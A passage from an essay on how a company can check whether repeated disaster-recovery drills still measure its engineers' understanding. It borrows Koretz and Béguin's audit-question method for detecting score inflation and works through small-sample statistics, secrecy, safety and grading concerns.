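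However, Claude could write all 60 answers in far less time than the engineers, who could then bring them to the drill as notes. They would still have to recognise which answer fitted, and an answer written for one damaged shard wouldn't necessarily fit another. But if the notes were good enough, the drill would again be testing whether people can find the right page. The organisers would have to limit notes to what the engineers wrote themselves, or choose faults that depend on how the team built its stack that week.

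## Checking whether drill results still track understanding

Engineers can learn even a varied set of tasks, so a company needs a way to notice when its drill has stopped measuring understanding. The invented company has no independent second test to compare with the drill. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (2010), by Béguin and Koretz, who found the inflated scores in Kentucky, presents a method for school systems in a similar position.

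### An audit inside the test

A self-monitoring assessment keeps most of the exam as it is and replaces the rest with audit questions, which cover the same subject but avoid the patterns that let teachers predict the other questions. A gain is probably real if pupils improve about as much on both kinds, and probably inflated if they improve mainly on the predictable questions. Pupils answer both kinds in the same sitting, so they have less reason to try harder on one than on the other.

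*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) gives an example based on Pythagoras' theorem. Pupils can't work out square roots by hand, so examiners usually choose triangles whose sides are whole numbers, often 3, 4 and 5. A pupil who memorises the most common sets of numbers can answer correctly without learning the theorem. A suitable audit question would allow a calculator and have an answer that isn't a whole number.

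In a rebuild drill, the equivalent is a task that the team has not seen or practised and could not have predicted in detail. It can concern a part of the domain that earlier drills left out, such as the edge servers, or present a familiar problem in an unfamiliar way. Presentation alone can affect difficulty. Koretz and Béguin cite a study of the GRE, an American exam for admission to postgraduate courses, in which candidates generally found mathematics questions easier when they were close variants of other questions than when they shared only the mathematics with them.

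Testers who include audit questions from the first year can compare results on audit and regular questions before anyone has rehearsed. But they have to guess which shortcuts teachers will find, and teachers may learn the audit questions too. To reduce that second risk, testers can prepare several sets of audit questions at the start and rotate them. Testers who wait a few years can target the shortcuts in the coaching books, but they can't measure any score inflation up to then because they don't know how pupils would have done on the audit questions at the start. A company that adds fresh tasks after five rounds has the same problem. A poor result could mean that the engineers had rehearsed the old tasks, or just that the new ones are hard.

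### Three trials in New York

Koretz and colleagues tested whether audit questions could detect score inflation on New York State's mathematics tests in three grades. They already knew that the scores were inflated, because the eighth-grade average had risen nearly seven times as much on the state test as on NAEP over roughly the same years.

One study put six audit questions into a trial run of new exam questions, but few pupils took each version, and some may not have tried hard. Another added audit questions to the real tests. This reached many more pupils, but each got at most four audit questions.

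The third study was unplanned. In response to concerns about score inflation, the state had lengthened its tests and added questions on standards it had never tested. The researchers used those questions as the audit. This gave them large numbers of pupils and more audit questions per pupil than in the other two studies, but they had not chosen the questions, which covered only one of the four types they wanted to try.

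The researchers looked at which pupils had the widest gap between their scores on the two kinds of question, because low scores on audit questions were not enough to show inflation when those questions might have been harder. Teachers have a strong reason to coach pupils who scored just below the pass mark the year before, so the gap should be wider for them. In many of the trials, the gap was related as expected to having scored just below the mark and to school poverty, which earlier research had also linked to test preparation. In a number of other trials, there was no relationship.

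The paper argues that its designs were severely biased against finding an effect. If so, the positive results are encouraging and the null results are hard to interpret. The trials show that an audit can detect inflation that researchers already know about, but not that it will always do so or that it can measure the amount. A company that finds no gap in one round therefore can't conclude that nobody has rehearsed.

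An earlier comparison from Kentucky is closer to a repeated drill, because the state reused some of its questions. Koretz and Béguin report that in three of four mathematics comparisons, new questions were slightly harder relative to old ones at schools with larger gains. Reading showed no such relationship. They think the method could work better than it did here, because the new questions resembled the old ones and coaching may have helped with both.

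### Twelve repeated tasks and twelve fresh ones

Suppose the invented company had started checking in the first round. Its organisers write 36 short tasks, mostly planted faults based on its incident records, and divide them at random into three sets of 12. The team attempts the first set in every round, the second set only in round one, and the third set only in round five. Eight engineers working in pairs, with half a day for each task, can attempt 24 tasks in three days.

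| | First round | Fifth round | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tasks solved | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 5 |
| Fresh tasks solved | 6 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 1 |

The team gained five tasks on the repeated set and one on the fresh sets, so about a fifth of the gain carried over and the rest looks like rehearsal. A manager who saw only the results on the repeated tasks would think the team could solve 92% of such problems, but the results on the fresh tasks suggest 58%.

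But 12 tasks are a small sample of those the organisers could have set. The Wilson interval, a standard way to allow for this, gives a 95% range of roughly 32% to 81% for the share of such tasks the team could solve in the fifth round, and 25% to 75% for the first. The change between the rounds could plausibly be anything from a fall of 28 percentage points to a rise of 42. The gain on the repeated tasks was also about 42 points, so anywhere from none to almost all of that gain could have carried over.

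The gap between 11 and 7 in the fifth round isn't conclusive either. If the team were equally good at both kinds of task, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 15% of the time. With so few tasks, the company can be confident only about very large gaps. For example, if the team had solved all 12 repeated tasks and only three fresh ones, chance would produce a gap at least that wide less than 0.1% of the time.

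Pooling several rounds would narrow the range. If the team solved 7 of 12 fresh tasks in each of four rounds, the total would be 28 of 48, with a range of 44% to 71%. However, this is an average over the whole period, so it would not show any improvement during that time.

Pooling teams' results makes change easier to measure. Suppose five teams each went from 6 to 7 on the fresh tasks and made the same five-task gain on the repeated ones. Together they would have solved 30 of 60 fresh tasks in the first round and 35 of 60 in the fifth, so the change would lie between a fall of 9 points and a rise of 25. The company could then conclude that much of the 42-point gain on repeated tasks had not carried over to fresh ones, though it still couldn't say that its engineers understood their stacks any better.

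These ranges are too narrow if results on different tasks are correlated, as they probably are. If one engineer has flu, a team could fail several tasks in the same week. Grading the engineers' reasoning on each task, as in the data-order example, would give the company more information than a pass or a fail.

Even if the tasks are divided at random, the later set could be harder by luck, which would also change the answer. To check, the company could give both fresh sets to another team that knows a similar stack and has never taken part in these drills. Suppose that team solves seven of the first-round tasks but only five of the fifth-round tasks. The later set then looks two tasks harder, so the invented team's adjusted gain is three tasks instead of one, and three-fifths of the improvement carried over instead of one-fifth. The two-task difference could easily be luck as well, so the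 company would want to test several outside teams before relying on the adjustment.

Koretz and Béguin suggest a similar check with pupils from another district or state, but warn that these pupils may not try as hard. In one trial they knew of, most high-school pupils left difficult written questions blank. Such low effort would make the audit questions look harder than they are and inflation look smaller. Similarly, if the outside engineers gave up early on the fresh tasks, the invented team would look better than it was.

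### Running the drill without spoiling it

The people who write the tasks should have nothing to gain from a good result. Koretz and Béguin see this as a political barrier in schools, where everyone wants higher scores and an audit can only leave the gains as they are or reduce them. Overcoming it would take a change of policy or an independent party. A company could ask engineers from another team, as long as they don't report to the manager whose team is taking the drill. This would mainly take up the engineers' time. If a task takes two days to write and half a day to try out, 12 fresh tasks take 30 working days. The drill takes 40 if eight engineers each spend five days on it.

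Each task must stay secret from the team, so its writer, tester and safety reviewer, who all need to see it, can't take part. Teams that share a task should attempt it on the same day, because engineers will talk about it afterwards, just as pilots do. If a result looks suspicious, the company can retest the team with different tasks. Chicago's public schools introduced retesting in 2002, and according to Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat*, the results strongly supported a method researchers had developed for detecting cheating.

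Too much secrecy would be unfair to the engineers. Koretz (2015) says in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* that unpredictable high-stakes tests can provoke intense protests from teachers and parents. Engineers would have a similar complaint if nobody told them what they were supposed to know. The company can publish the domain and the grading standard while keeping the tasks secret. This gives the team some help preparing, mostly by telling it what to study.

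The company also has to decide whether to announce the date. If it does, engineers can plan their other work, but a manager can also stage the drill, for example by freezing changes to the stack. A surprise drill prevents this but disrupts the week, and the result depends partly on who happens to be available. One compromise is to announce the date but copy the production stack on an unannounced day beforehand, leaving out customers' data. A last-minute freeze would then not affect the version the team has to work with.

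If the same engineers always do the same jobs, a good result may depend on one or two of them. The organisers could pair people at random for each task and leave out one randomly chosen engineer each round. They could also compare new members' results with those of the rest of the team. If someone who joined last month solves the repeated tasks as well as her colleagues, the team's advantage on those tasks probably comes from its notes. Rotating people makes results harder to compare between rounds, since a change may only reflect who took part. It also takes engineers away from the work they do best.

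Reusing fresh tasks would save a lot of writing, but engineers who had seen them before could have written down the solutions. With three sets of 12 tasks and a drill every six months, each set would come back after a year and a half, when many of the same engineers would still be on the team. Schools can reuse exam questions because most of the pupils are new each year. The organisers could refuse to explain the answers, but then the engineers would learn much less from their failures. A company with several teams can explain a task to one team and later give it to another, provided nobody passes on the answer. A company with only one team will probably have to write new tasks for each round.

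It also has to decide whether anything should depend on the fresh tasks. If nothing depends on them, engineers may save their effort for the repeated tasks, which they will recognise by the fifth round, and the gap will look like rehearsal. If pay depends on them, engineers have a reason to find out the tasks in advance. A bonus for every task solved would still encourage rehearsal, because only half of the tasks are fresh and the earlier bonus example required more than 60%. A milder option is to follow a poor result with protected study hours and another drill, without recording the result in anyone's performance review. Engineers would still have some reason to do well, though probably less than if money were at stake.

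If the stakes later rose, the company would need to check the drill again. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), from a handbook on testing, agrees with earlier work by Koretz and a colleague that validity evidence from low-stakes conditions is not enough to justify using a test for accountability. So a trial that went well while nobody outside the team cared about the results wouldn't show how the drill would work once the company's board relied on them.

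### Should recovery and understanding have separate drills?

Rehearsal helps engineers restore a lost cluster quickly but makes their understanding harder to measure, so the company could run two kinds of drill. In a recovery drill, the team would know the task, use its runbook and scripts, and try to restore a working system as fast as possible. An audit drill would use new tasks to test whether the engineers can diagnose faults, predict the stack's behaviour and explain its design.

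With separate recovery and audit drills, the company could welcome the fall in recovery time from nine days to two without taking it as evidence of understanding. The referee would no longer have to decide whether scripts count as notes. The company could also reward speed in the recovery drill without corrupting the audit results, although a large enough reward would still take time away from study.

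The main argument against a separate audit drill is that people may treat it as less important. Pupils can't easily neglect audit questions when they are part of the regular test. A separate drill is easy to postpone in a busy quarter, and a manager could show the board only the recovery times. Two drills also take more of the engineers' time than one.

Separating the drills could also leave out a skill that matters in a real loss. An engineer usually starts with the runbook, notices that something doesn't fit and has to decide whether to stop. If she always follows the runbook in one drill and never has it in the other, neither drill tests that decision.

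Keeping the scores separate is probably more important than holding the drills in different weeks. The company could run both drills in the same week and require managers to report the results together. It could occasionally plant a fault in the recovery drill that makes the runbook's next step wrong, and exclude that round from the trend in recovery times. It should also keep some repeated tasks in the audit drill, since a rebuild time in days can't be compared directly with the number of fresh tasks solved. A company that can run only one kind of drill has to decide which worries it more, a long outage or the loss of its engineers' understanding.

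### Comparable rounds, safe systems and competent auditors

Fresh tasks make it harder to compare one round with the next. If the team solves seven tasks in June and five in December, the December tasks may have been harder. This is one reason Koretz and Béguin don't recommend making a whole exam unpredictable. The repeated tasks provide some continuity, and trying the fresh ones on another team gives a rough check on their difficulty.

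Similar questions make scores easier to compare and reduce random error, but under pressure to raise scores they can produce what Koretz calls "more precise but often badly misleading estimates". The invented team's rebuild times are precise but misleading in the same way.

Secret drills can be unsafe because engineers might mistake a planted fault for a real failure and start changing live systems, or the fault might spread. After the Workday outage, which began during a disaster-recovery test, a manager would be right to refuse a test that nobody had reviewed. But the tasks only need to be secret from the people taking the drill, so a safety reviewer can check every one. The organisers can also tell everyone when a drill is under way, run it on a sealed cluster and agree on a signal for stopping. Engineers on call for the live service should stay out of that round.

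A sealed cluster is less realistic than production, but that matters less to a company testing its engineers' understanding than to Google, which tests live systems mainly to find faults in them.

A harder objection is that auditors need the understanding they are testing for. If the company has lost it, there may be nobody who can write or grade the tasks. Some tasks require less of that understanding. Planting a fault takes less knowledge than finding one, because an organiser who damages a randomly chosen checkpoint already knows the answer. Graders can check many predictions against what the running system does. They can also use past incidents if somebody established the cause at the time.

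Grading an explanation or a design change takes much more knowledge. The company could ask its remaining experts, former employees or engineers who work on a similar stack elsewhere. It could also ask Claude to grade the answers, but then any mistake Claude makes about the stack could become part of the marking scheme. An engineer who correctly blamed a lost cache for the rise in requests might lose points for not recommending more servers. It would be safer to use Claude only to draft tasks whose answers the organisers can confirm by running the system, and to hide the drafts from the team.

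If the company can't find anyone who can grade explanations of its checkpoint store, it should report that to the board with the other results. It may also have nobody who could repair an unfamiliar fault in the store without AI.
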